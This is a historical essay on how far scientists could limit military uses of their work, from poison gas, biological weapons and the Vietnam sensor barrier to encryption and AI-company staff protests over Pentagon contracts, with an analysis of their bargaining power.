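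In May 1969, every agency involved began a six-month review. On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would do only defensive research. He also renounced first use of chemical weapons but kept the stockpile of those weapons.

Sources disagree about whether Nixon gave up anything the military wanted when he renounced biological weapons. The review concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. The Nixon Foundation, which has an interest in the story, says the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that they were unnecessary. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* objects that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale. On this account, American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", and Nixon renounced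 the weapons partly to mislead those countries into thinking they were not worth the effort. He was also under heavy criticism for spraying herbicides in Vietnam.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a weapon that works well can still be worth little to a country that already has thousands of nuclear warheads, and can endanger that country if others copy it. Meselson had been arguing much the same since 1963, so it is hard to tell whether he persuaded officials or they reached the conclusion on their own.

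Meselson's influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things make but chemists could also synthesise. The November announcement had left their status unclear. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to have them, the State Department wanted to give them up entirely, and Nixon's adviser Kissinger recommended a compromise that would allow synthesised toxins. In January 1970, Meselson circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Nixon chose a complete ban, which went further than Kissinger had recommended.

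Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the only section of the paper that had mattered to Nixon was about the president's authority and credibility, and contained no biology. It drew on a *Washington Post* editorial on how he could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon reportedly added, more crudely, that nobody cared about toxins anyway. The story is second-hand, and Meselson makes some errors elsewhere in the interview, such as crediting Reagan with proposing the ABM Treaty. But Kissinger's copy of the paper survives with his assistant's markings, so it did reach the people making the decision.

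In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which began as a British draft. It banned biological weapons altogether but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union was then starting a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian maker of drugs and vaccines that eventually had about forty research and production facilities. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director for science at Biopreparat, said the whole programme had about 70,000 scientists and technicians, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

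Thousands of Soviet scientists helped to violate the ban that American scientists had helped to win. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who had worked in it, some of whom defected while others published their accounts in Russia after 1991. However, the National Defense University notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

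Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed after the United States withdrew. Meselson partly blames the American drug manufacturers' association, which he says assumed, without asking its members, that inspections would hurt them. The head of the drug company Merck told Meselson, too late, that he would have welcomed inspectors. Chemical manufacturers cooperated more on the ban on chemical weapons, and DuPont and Monsanto lent staff to help design its inspections.

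### Herbicides in Vietnam

American aircraft began spraying herbicides over South Vietnam in 1962 to strip leaves from forests and destroy crops. Biologists protested from the mid-1960s, among them Arthur Galston of Yale, whose early research had contributed to the development of defoliants. Officials replied that the chemicals were ordinary weedkillers.

That became harder to maintain in 1969, when results came out from a government-funded study. It had found that 2,4,5-T, one of the two ingredients of Agent Orange, caused birth defects in laboratory animals. In April 1970 the government restricted some uses of 2,4,5-T at home, and on the same day the Pentagon suspended the use of Agent Orange in Vietnam. That summer Meselson led a team there for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The team found large areas of dead mangrove forest and concluded that destroying crops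 had mostly hurt civilians. In December the White House announced that it would phase out the spraying, and the last aircraft flew in January 1971. President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war in 1975, with exceptions such as clearing vegetation around bases.

By 1971 American troops were leaving Vietnam and the spraying was less useful to them than in 1965, so the military gave up relatively little. But the animal study probably ended the spraying sooner, because it is difficult for a government to keep spraying foreign villages with a chemical it has just restricted on its own farms. The campaign to stop it still took about six years, and the aircraft did most of their spraying in that time.

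### Expert networks and their critics

Political scientists have tried to explain how experts without formal power could affect such decisions. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits the ABM Treaty largely to an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share theories and standards of evidence. No leader had experienced a nuclear war between two armed powers, so leaders based their expectations on abstract models that the specialists supplied. The American government adopted the specialists' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and these ideas then spread to Moscow. The historian James Cameron likewise notes that the agreements of 1972 fitted the theory of the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought the purpose of arms control was to keep the superpower balance stable.

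Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, puts more weight on contacts across the Iron Curtain. He traces the influence of Pugwash and similar groups on Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. Abrams (2001), who reviewed the book in *Physics Today*, was persuaded, and thought that officials in both Washington and Moscow had listened to the scientists because they were credible. Many other observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give Reagan sole credit for ending the Cold War. Whether or not that view is right about the 1980s, it has no bearing on treaties signed in 1963 and 1972.

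Adler's own account, in which the government selected the experts' ideas, raises a better objection. Officials had many experts to choose from and may have picked those whose theories justified what they already wanted to do. Answering this objection requires cases in which officials changed their minds. Nixon went beyond Kissinger's advice on toxins, and Soviet leaders came to accept limits on missile defence. The Soviet change is the best evidence for Evangelista's view, though much of the testimony comes from people who took part in the meetings. Nixon's retreat from twelve missile sites to one is weaker evidence because the Senate forced it.

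### What the limits cost the military

The campaigns had several advantages that the Chicago scientists lacked in 1945. Meselson knew Kissinger, and Garwin and Bethe were senior advisers whom senators wanted to hear. Most of the campaigners also had a finding that any voter could understand, such as strontium in baby teeth or birth defects in laboratory animals. Protests in the suburbs gave senators a reason to care about decoys. But access and expertise had not been enough for Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, and Johnson deployed Sentinel against his own scientists' advice.

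How little military capability a limit took away seems to have mattered most, because in several cases governments accepted only the limits that left their main weapons programs intact. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere but kept the underground tests that let them go on designing warheads. In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept the chemical stockpile. The 1972 agreement on missile defences left the United States and the Soviet Union free to put more warheads on each missile. In each case, the accepted and refused limits involved the same governments, the same period and many of the same scientists, so differences in access or publicity are unlikely to explain the different results.

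Scientists could sometimes change how much officials thought they would lose by giving up a weapon, though. Garwin and Bethe persuaded senators that missile defence was less valuable by showing how an enemy could defeat it. Meselson argued that anthrax weapons would help America's poorer enemies. Both arguments gave officials reasons to think that their own country would be better off without the weapon. In 1945 Franck's committee could not tell Stimson that the atomic bomb would fail or that it was useless against Japan.

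## Did scientists keep more control over other military technologies?

Meselson, Garwin and Bethe all wanted governments to do without a weapon. Developers of other military technologies had different aims, and some were better placed to pursue them. Fritz Haber, the German chemist who did most to introduce poison gas in the First World War, wanted his army to use it.

### Poison gas

Haber ran a chemistry institute in Berlin and had found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Germany depended on this process for explosives after the British blockade cut off imported nitrates. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, trace how he moved from explosives to gas. In September 1914, with the armies stuck in trenches, the German high command set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to look for useful chemicals. The army tried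 a sneezing powder, and then shells filled with a tear gas that hardly evaporated in the cold of the Eastern Front. The chief of the high command, Erich von Falkenhayn, then decided to use lethal chemicals. Haber, who had since joined the committee, suggested chlorine, which is heavier than air and would sink into the enemy's trenches. He wanted to fire it in shells, but the army wanted to save ammunition, so he proposed releasing it from cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

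Most senior officers, including Falkenhayn, distrusted the idea, and many detested gas as a weapon. But two generals near Ypres, in Belgium, were willing to try it. At Haber's urging, the army gave scientists many of the officer posts in the gas units. James Franck, who chaired the Chicago committee of 1945, served in these units, as did Otto Hahn, who later discovered fission with Strassmann. On 22 April 1915, after the wind had spoiled seven attempts, the units released 150 tons of chlorine along about six kilometres of front. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured 5,000. The Germans took a good deal of ground but had too few reserves ready to go further, because the high command had doubted the weapon.

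Haber probably had more influence over the use of a weapon than any of the Chicago scientists did, partly because he was asking for something easier. He needed only one or two willing commanders to get gas used, while Franck in 1945 had to change the minds of everyone who could have ordered the bombing.

Haber did once ask for restraint, though for purely military reasons. By 1917 the army had taken command of his institute, which he still directed and which grew to about 1,500 staff. Its staff had developed mustard gas, a blistering agent. Haber told General Erich Ludendorff that using it made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies copied it. His objection did not stop the army, which began firing the gas that July. British chemists identified it within three days, and about a year later France was making its own, as he had warned.

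After the war, Haber defended gas as humane, arguing that it could break the stalemate and shorten the fighting. Friedrich and James cite an estimate that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million. Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, who had a doctorate in chemistry, rejected chemical warfare as a "perversion of science", according to the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*. She had no part in the programme, so she had no work to withhold from it.

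If Haber had refused, Germany would probably still have used gas, though perhaps later and on a smaller scale. France had fired grenades containing a toxic irritant in August 1914, and the German committee already included Walther Nernst, one of the country's leading chemists. Haber told Allied investigators that chemists had known about all the important poisons before the war.

### The sensor barrier in Vietnam

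By the summer of 1966, American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for more than a year. Men and supplies still reached the South, many of them through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths. JASON, a group of university scientists who spent part of each summer studying problems for the Pentagon, wanted to help end the bombing. Seymour Deitchman, an analyst who worked with them, writes in *An Insider's Account* that they hoped a barrier against infiltration would ease the pressure to bomb the North.

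According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher had already suggested in January 1966 that the United States build a 160-mile barrier of minefields, ditches and barbed wire, and then stop the bombing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would take six or seven divisions and up to four years. The JASON scientists designed a version that relied mainly on aircraft and needed few soldiers on the ground.

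In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966) proposed one system to stop people on foot and another to stop trucks. Against people, aircraft would scatter small mines called Gravel over the equivalent of a strip 100 kilometres long and 5 wide. Acoustic detectors, adapted from the Navy's listening buoys, would pick up the explosions. The scientists also considered scattering aspirin-sized bomblets that would make a loud noise when stepped on. Patrol aircraft would monitor the detectors day and night and call in cluster-bomb strikes, after which aircraft would drop new mines on the area. Against trucks, detectors every mile or so along the roads in Laos would trigger similar strikes.

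Each month the barrier would need about 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 detectors and 500 strike flights. It would cost roughly $800 million a year. The scientists expected the North Vietnamese to learn to cope with the first version, perhaps quickly, so the Americans would have to keep improving it.

Bombing was therefore part of the design from the start. The scientists meant it to fall on thinly populated border country and hoped it would replace the bombing of the North. But their report did not make the barrier conditional on ending that bombing. Its four recommendations dealt with intelligence, a task force, and better mines and sensors. A general who read only those could reasonably have seen the barrier as another way to attack the trail.

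George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked at Los Alamos and later advised Eisenhower, did ask for a condition. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes his recollection of telephoning the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, in late 1966. McNamara wanted him to advise the task force building the barrier. Kistiakowsky said he opposed the administration's policy in Vietnam and would take the job only on the understanding that the barrier could make bombing the North unnecessary. McNamara assured him that, if the barrier succeeded, he would try to use it to stop the bombing.

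McNamara had promised only to try, and only if the barrier worked. He could not bind the President or his own successor to this. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, welcomed new devices but did not think it wise "to have the scientists deeply involved in tactical employment". In November 1966 he called the idea that a barrier could end the bombing "completely unrealistic thinking".

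Kistiakowsky also needed proof that the barrier worked, which he did not have. When early tests in 1967 had limited success, he urged the government not to wait for better results before stopping the bombing. He wrote that somebody would have to claim convincingly that the barrier worked "without really knowing that this is so". Few officials were willing to do that. A member of the National Security Council staff already suspected the JASON scientists of judging the barrier far more generously than they had judged the bombing. Bridger's account partly supports this suspicion, because the scientists calculated the barrier's success rate assuming the enemy took no countermeasures. They may have been more candid in person. Deitchman, who cautions that his memories are nearly forty years old, says they told McNamara the chance of success was about one in twenty.

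In January 1968 the military diverted sensors meant for the barrier near the border between North and South Vietnam to Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where they helped direct artillery and air strikes. McNamara left office the next month, and work on that part of the barrier never resumed. The part in Laos survived under the name Igloo White. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, and other aircraft relayed the signals to computers in Thailand. Analysts there worked out where truck convoys were heading and passed the positions on for air strikes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force command in Saigon ruled that the sensors would add to its other attacks on the trail, not replace them.

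President Johnson stopped bombing the North in 1968, as Kistiakowsky had wanted, but he did so to help peace talks. The Air Force then concentrated on the trail in Laos, using the sensors to help find targets. William Sullivan, the American ambassador to Laos, had instead predicted in a *Letter From the Ambassador to Laos* that if the United States set up a barrier and suspended the bombing of the North, it would soon have to stop bombing Laos as well.

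The Air Force used the sensors in Laos much as the scientists had designed them to be used, but it never accepted that they should replace other bombing. The sensors may not have served even their military purpose well. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, but Senate staff pointed out that its claims for the past year exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came down the whole trail without being detected. By then Kistiakowsky had resigned from government work without a public protest.

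Other JASON members had refused to join the project. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought a defensive strategy was morally better than bombing a whole country but could not put right a war that was wrong from the beginning. In 1966 he heard a senior official suggest throwing in "a nuke now and then". He and three colleagues responded with a study of what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They left out moral arguments because they thought military readers would pay more attention to an analysis of the military consequences. As Deitchman remembers it, they concluded that the United States risked much more harm than its enemies did.

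Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons when he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, and he thinks the study had the desired effect. This is weak evidence, because Bridger reports that most scholars think Johnson and McNamara firmly opposed using nuclear weapons anyway, and in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh. Even so, Dyson's group was better placed than Kistiakowsky, since generals could not use a study of why nuclear weapons would backfire to help them drop more bombs.

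### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put them into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which has strains that live in the human gut, and some biologists worried that they might accidentally create a strain that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics.

Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll raised the hazards in a letter to the journal *Science* in 1973. The following year Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues published another letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the resulting moratorium as voluntary and widely accepted. The biologists could make it work because hardly anyone else yet had the materials or the skill.

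In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out in *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*. Scientists would build containment into the design of every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, ranging from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms, or biological, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also wanted to keep postponing a few kinds of experiment, including copying the genes for powerful toxins. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines and required the scientists it funded to follow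 them.

Asilomar, often held up as a model of self-regulation, produced rules about accidents. Biological weapons had been among the worries behind the moratorium, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article. But the organisers kept the subject off the programme. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the problem. Their final statement mentioned biological warfare only weakly.

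The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor reason to leave weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, because it had no inspections. The Soviet Union sent three scientists to the meeting when there were secret plans at home to use recombinant DNA in weapons. But a debate about weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, and it might have kept the meeting from agreeing on anything. The organisers had some power over experiments in laboratories like their own, but they could not control a secret programme whose scientists could read the published methods.

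The biologists also gave up relatively little, since the moratorium lasted less than a year and most of the work then continued. Nobody was asking them to hand over a weapon, and no American general had made plans that depended on their experiments.

### Encryption

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work on codes. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had most of the expertise.

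In an ordinary code, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way to avoid this problem, now called public-key encryption. Each person publishes one of two related keys and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it.

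The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a practical method. The public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, which are easy to multiply. Anyone who could recover the primes from the product could work out the private key, but there was no known way to do this in a reasonable time.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' professional association that publishing encryption research might break arms export law, which treated encryption as a munition. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October to spare the students the legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin computer scientist's patent application, then withdrew it after protests. The NSA later had to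 settle for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication.

The government kept control over encryption exports for longer. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, who could sell stronger encryption. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. The companies' complaints probably mattered at least as much as the academics' arguments.

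The academics had wanted strong encryption to be available to everybody, and they largely succeeded, but this meant giving up any say over who used it. A bank, a criminal or an army could read the same papers, much as anyone can run an AI model once its developer has released the weights. MIT patented the method, but the patent applied only in the United States and expired in 2000. It also could not have kept the American military from using the method, because the government had helped pay for the research and could use the method without a licence.

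The academics who published public-key encryption would not have gained much control over governments by keeping quiet. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found equivalent methods by the mid-1970s, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. If the academics had not published, the public could have gone without public-key encryption for some years, but the intelligence agencies would still have had it.

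### Comparing the four cases

| Technology | Who held it | When the developers acted | Means of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | The German army, which also took over Haber's institute | Before the first chlorine attack, and again before the army used mustard gas | Advice | The army adopted Haber's weapon and went against his one objection |
| Vietnam sensor barrier | The American military | Before anyone had built the system | Advice, and a private assurance from McNamara | The military used the sensors to direct bombing in Laos |
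| Recombinant DNA | University biologists | Soon after the first experiments | Withholding work, then safety rules backed by research funding | The biologists limited their own experiments but not military use |
| Encryption | Academics, until they published, and secretly GCHQ | Before the government could make the work secret | None after publication, apart from an American patent | The government lost its monopoly and the authors could not limit use |

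Timing alone does not explain these results. Kistiakowsky got his assurance before anyone had built the barrier, which was early by the standards of the atomic bomb, but the military owned the aircraft and mines and could carry on without him. The biologists could stop their own experiments without asking anyone. Haber and the army wanted much the same thing for most of the war, so his success is little evidence of whether he could have restrained it.

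Vermeer suggests that the way scientists governed genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but potentially very dangerous, and advises caution about copying the approach taken to encryption. The genetic engineering model seems sensible for accidents and reckless research, but it is less helpful for military use, which the Asilomar organisers left out.

Of the developers discussed here, only the biologists and the cryptographers held a technology independently of the military, and neither group tried to keep an army from using it. We therefore cannot learn from their cases whether developers in that position would succeed if they tried.

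## Why do scientists lose bargaining power once a technology works?

Developers who want to limit a technology's use can usually offer a government only their continued work in return. The value of that offer depends on how quickly and cheaply the government can replace them. In early 1943 Groves could not replace the physicists who objected to joining the Army, so he gave way. By August 1945 he had two working designs, operating plants and trained staff, and no single physicist could have held up the next bomb for long.

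### From people to recipes

Before anyone knows how to make a technology work, a government needs the few people likely to find out. Ord thinks some individuals may have changed the date of a working atomic bomb by a year or more. One of his examples is Kistiakowsky, who led the essential work on the plutonium bomb's inward explosion. Officials also relied on specialists to tell them whether a test would be safe, because no general could have checked the physics. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed a theoretical possibility that the heat of a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Further calculations persuaded the physicists that the atmosphere could not ignite.

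Once the specialists find a method, they write much of it down and teach the rest to others. After Nagasaki, the Americans expected to have another plutonium bomb about every ten days. Shortly after the war, they estimated that they could make ten to twelve plutonium bombs and six uranium bombs a year. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviets detailed knowledge of the implosion method, so they could use Kistiakowsky's work without ever having employed him.

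The uranium bomb depended less on scarce talent from the start. Its design was fairly simple, but separating the uranium took enormous amounts of money and low-skilled labour, and cost about three times as much as producing the plutonium. A rich government can sometimes use money to avoid depending on particular scientists.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar loss of leverage, which he called an obsolescing bargain, in a 1971 book about multinational companies. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company has more bargaining power at first because it can invest elsewhere and knows how to extract the ore. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot take it away. Local firms meanwhile learn the business and become possible replacements. The government then asks for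 more, from higher taxes to outright ownership.

Scientists lose leverage mainly through the second part of this process. A physicist can leave a laboratory more easily than a company can move a mine, but the laboratory can continue the work with the colleagues and notebooks the physicist leaves behind.

Foreign companies do not always lose bargaining power this way. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) covered 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin considered the existing evidence of obsolescing bargains in extractive industries strong, but he found no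 built-in tendency towards them in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues suggest this is because a manufacturer can keep a government dependent by supplying a stream of new technology. Carmakers in Mexico even gained bargaining power after they arrived, as local suppliers came to depend on them.

Scientists who have delivered a finished weapon have lost much of their bargaining power, like the mining company. They keep more of it if the government still wants their next result, as the carmakers did.

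### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a system is worth 100 a year to a government. If the supplier refuses to continue, the government loses that 100 a year until it finds a replacement.

| Situation | Expected value per year | Time to replace the supplier | Cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven system that officials give a one-in-ten chance of working | 10 | 3 years | 30 |
| Proven system, and nobody else knows how to make it | 100 | 3 years | 300 |
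| Proven system, with a written method and trained staff | 100 | 6 months | 50 |
| Proven system, with a rival supplier ready | 100 | Almost none | Close to 0 |

A supplier can demand no more than a refusal would cost the government. Suppose a limit on use would cost the government 20 a year for five years, or 100 in total. The government should accept the limit if the supplier would take three years to replace, but reject it if a replacement would take only six months.

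Proof that a technology works, by itself, gives scientists more bargaining power, because the government now knows what it would lose without them. They lose bargaining power when other people learn how to make the technology, which often happens at about the same time. Scientists therefore have the most leverage when officials already believe in a technology but still need particular people to make it. For the atomic bomb, this was roughly from 1942 until early 1945. In 1939 the physicists were nearly irreplaceable, but hardly any official thought the bomb was worth much.

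Companies have more bargaining power when they refuse together. Suppose that three companies can each replace the others immediately. If one refuses, the government loses almost nothing, but if all three refuse and it takes three years to create a fourth supplier, the government loses 300. Any one of them can end the joint refusal, however, and would then get the whole contract. If each company has an 80 per cent chance of continuing to refuse, independently of the others, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three will, and the government's expected loss is about 154. With ten companies, the expected loss falls to about 32. Real companies' choices are not independent, because they watch each other. If one publicly promises to refuse, that may encourage the others to do the same or tempt them to take its place.

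### Rotblat and Wiener

Joseph Rotblat joined Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late in the year that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

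Joseph Rotblat was studying gamma radiation and working with the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, before he left the Manhattan Project in late 1944. His colleagues carried on without him, and the Trinity test, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon, took place less than seven months later. Nothing suggests that his departure delayed it.

Security officers also kept Rotblat's example from spreading. They produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He refuted it easily, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

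From conversations before and after he left, Rotblat concluded that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those who had doubts, some stayed because they feared for their careers, and others because they thought the bomb would save American lives. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. The scientists who gave this reason meant to join the debate over the bomb's use only after the test, when the Army would no longer need them to make the weapon work.

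Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicly refused to send a researcher at an aircraft company a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) replied that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. But he admitted that the paper belonged to a government organisation, which could supply it, and that he was protesting only "pro forma".

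The aircraft company could write to someone else instead of Wiener. His other decision could have hurt the military more. He said he did not expect to publish any future work that militarists could use to do damage, and nobody else could supply that work. According to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also cancelled a talk at a conference on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. Military work on missiles and computers went ahead with other mathematicians, including Wiener's friend John von Neumann.

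### The Göttingen eighteen

In 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, jointly refused to work on nuclear weapons. Together the eighteen led most of the country's nuclear research. In November 1956 they had written privately to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, to oppose nuclear weapons for the West German army. At a meeting in January he shouted at them and threatened them with the law on treason. In April Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were merely a development of artillery.

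The scientists published their reply, which appears in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, a week later, on 12 April. They explained that each tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They wanted West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, and declared that none of them would help make, test or use one.

Adenauer had an election coming and wanted to end the quarrel quickly. On 17 April he met five of the scientists, and the government stated afterwards that it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask for their help. This was a small concession, because Adenauer had already renounced making such weapons in the treaties that restored West German sovereignty.

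The West German government could also get nuclear weapons without German physicists. The Harvard Crimson's *Arma Virosque* suggested at the time that the United States might have to share its warheads if the scientists held firm. In May 1957 Adenauer's government secretly accepted an American plan to give European allies the means to deliver nuclear weapons while the United States kept control of the warheads. West German units began training for this in 1958. In December 1957 Adenauer also told the American Secretary of State about a French and West German nuclear weapons research project that Italy would soon join, according to the Wilson Center's *John Foster Dulles, Memorandum of Conversation with Chancellor Adenauer* (1957). Charles de Gaulle ended that project in 1958 for France's own reasons.

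West Germany never built a bomb, and the scientists' refusal would have made one harder to build. But the government also depended on American protection, and its allies did not want a German bomb. These pressures are probably enough to explain why West Germany never built one.

### The pledge against missile defence

In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, partly using lasers and other weapons in space. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the twenty leading physics departments.

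The signers refused to work on the technology before anyone had proved it, when scientists are supposed to be hardest to replace. But the programme spent most of its money at weapons laboratories and defence companies, whose staff had not signed, and it still received many more university proposals than it could fund. A large share of the country's best physicists signed the pledge, but most of the people willing to do the work did not.

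The government never deployed the shield and ended the programme in 1993. Congress had regularly given Reagan less money than he asked for, and in 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. The Soviet Union then collapsed. The pledge may have helped make doubts about the programme respectable in Congress, but there is little sign that the programme failed because it lacked the people who signed.

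### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company should not be in the business of war. More than 4,000 of roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

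The employees won because Google needed them more than it needed the contract. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, which was a trivial sum for Google. Its managers hoped for much more later, however.

The Pentagon needed Google less because other contractors continued the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most prominent of them, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Maven among the American systems already in use. The protest changed what Google sold but did not limit what the military could do, except perhaps briefly.

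Google also published AI principles in June 2018, promising not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people or for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

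Google's promise on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. In April 2024 the company dismissed about fifty employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which suggests that managers were less afraid of losing staff than in 2018. On 4 February 2025 it removed the promise from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. The new principles referred more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights. Because Google had made the promise alone, it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

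### The staff letters of 2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their own employers to refuse the same two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. They wanted a joint refusal, which was the only kind that could have delayed the government for long.

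OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, although it said the agreement included similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said the company should have thought longer about surveillance and autonomous weapons. In April several hundred Google employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. News organisations soon reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in such work for any lawful purpose.

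Google's staff won in 2018 with a letter and a few resignations, but by 2026 the Pentagon was a much more valuable customer and could also punish a company that refused. Managers could point out that a competitor would take the work, and this time the competitor had a model of similar quality ready.

### Why joint refusals are rare

Secrecy makes it hard for people to refuse together. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Rotblat did not know that a British government committee was overseeing his bomb research in Liverpool, because he was not a British citizen. Someone who sees only part of a project cannot easily judge how essential that part is, or find others with the same doubts. Civilian AI researchers have a milder version of the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that these researchers often do not know that their work may affect combat.

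Money already spent also weakens a refusal by scientists. Ord attributes 89 per cent of the cost of the main uranium enrichment plant to building it and the rest to running it. By 1945, stopping would have saved little money and given up everything the plant could produce. Officials therefore had a good financial reason to continue even if they ignored past spending, and those who had to defend that spending to Congress also had a political reason.

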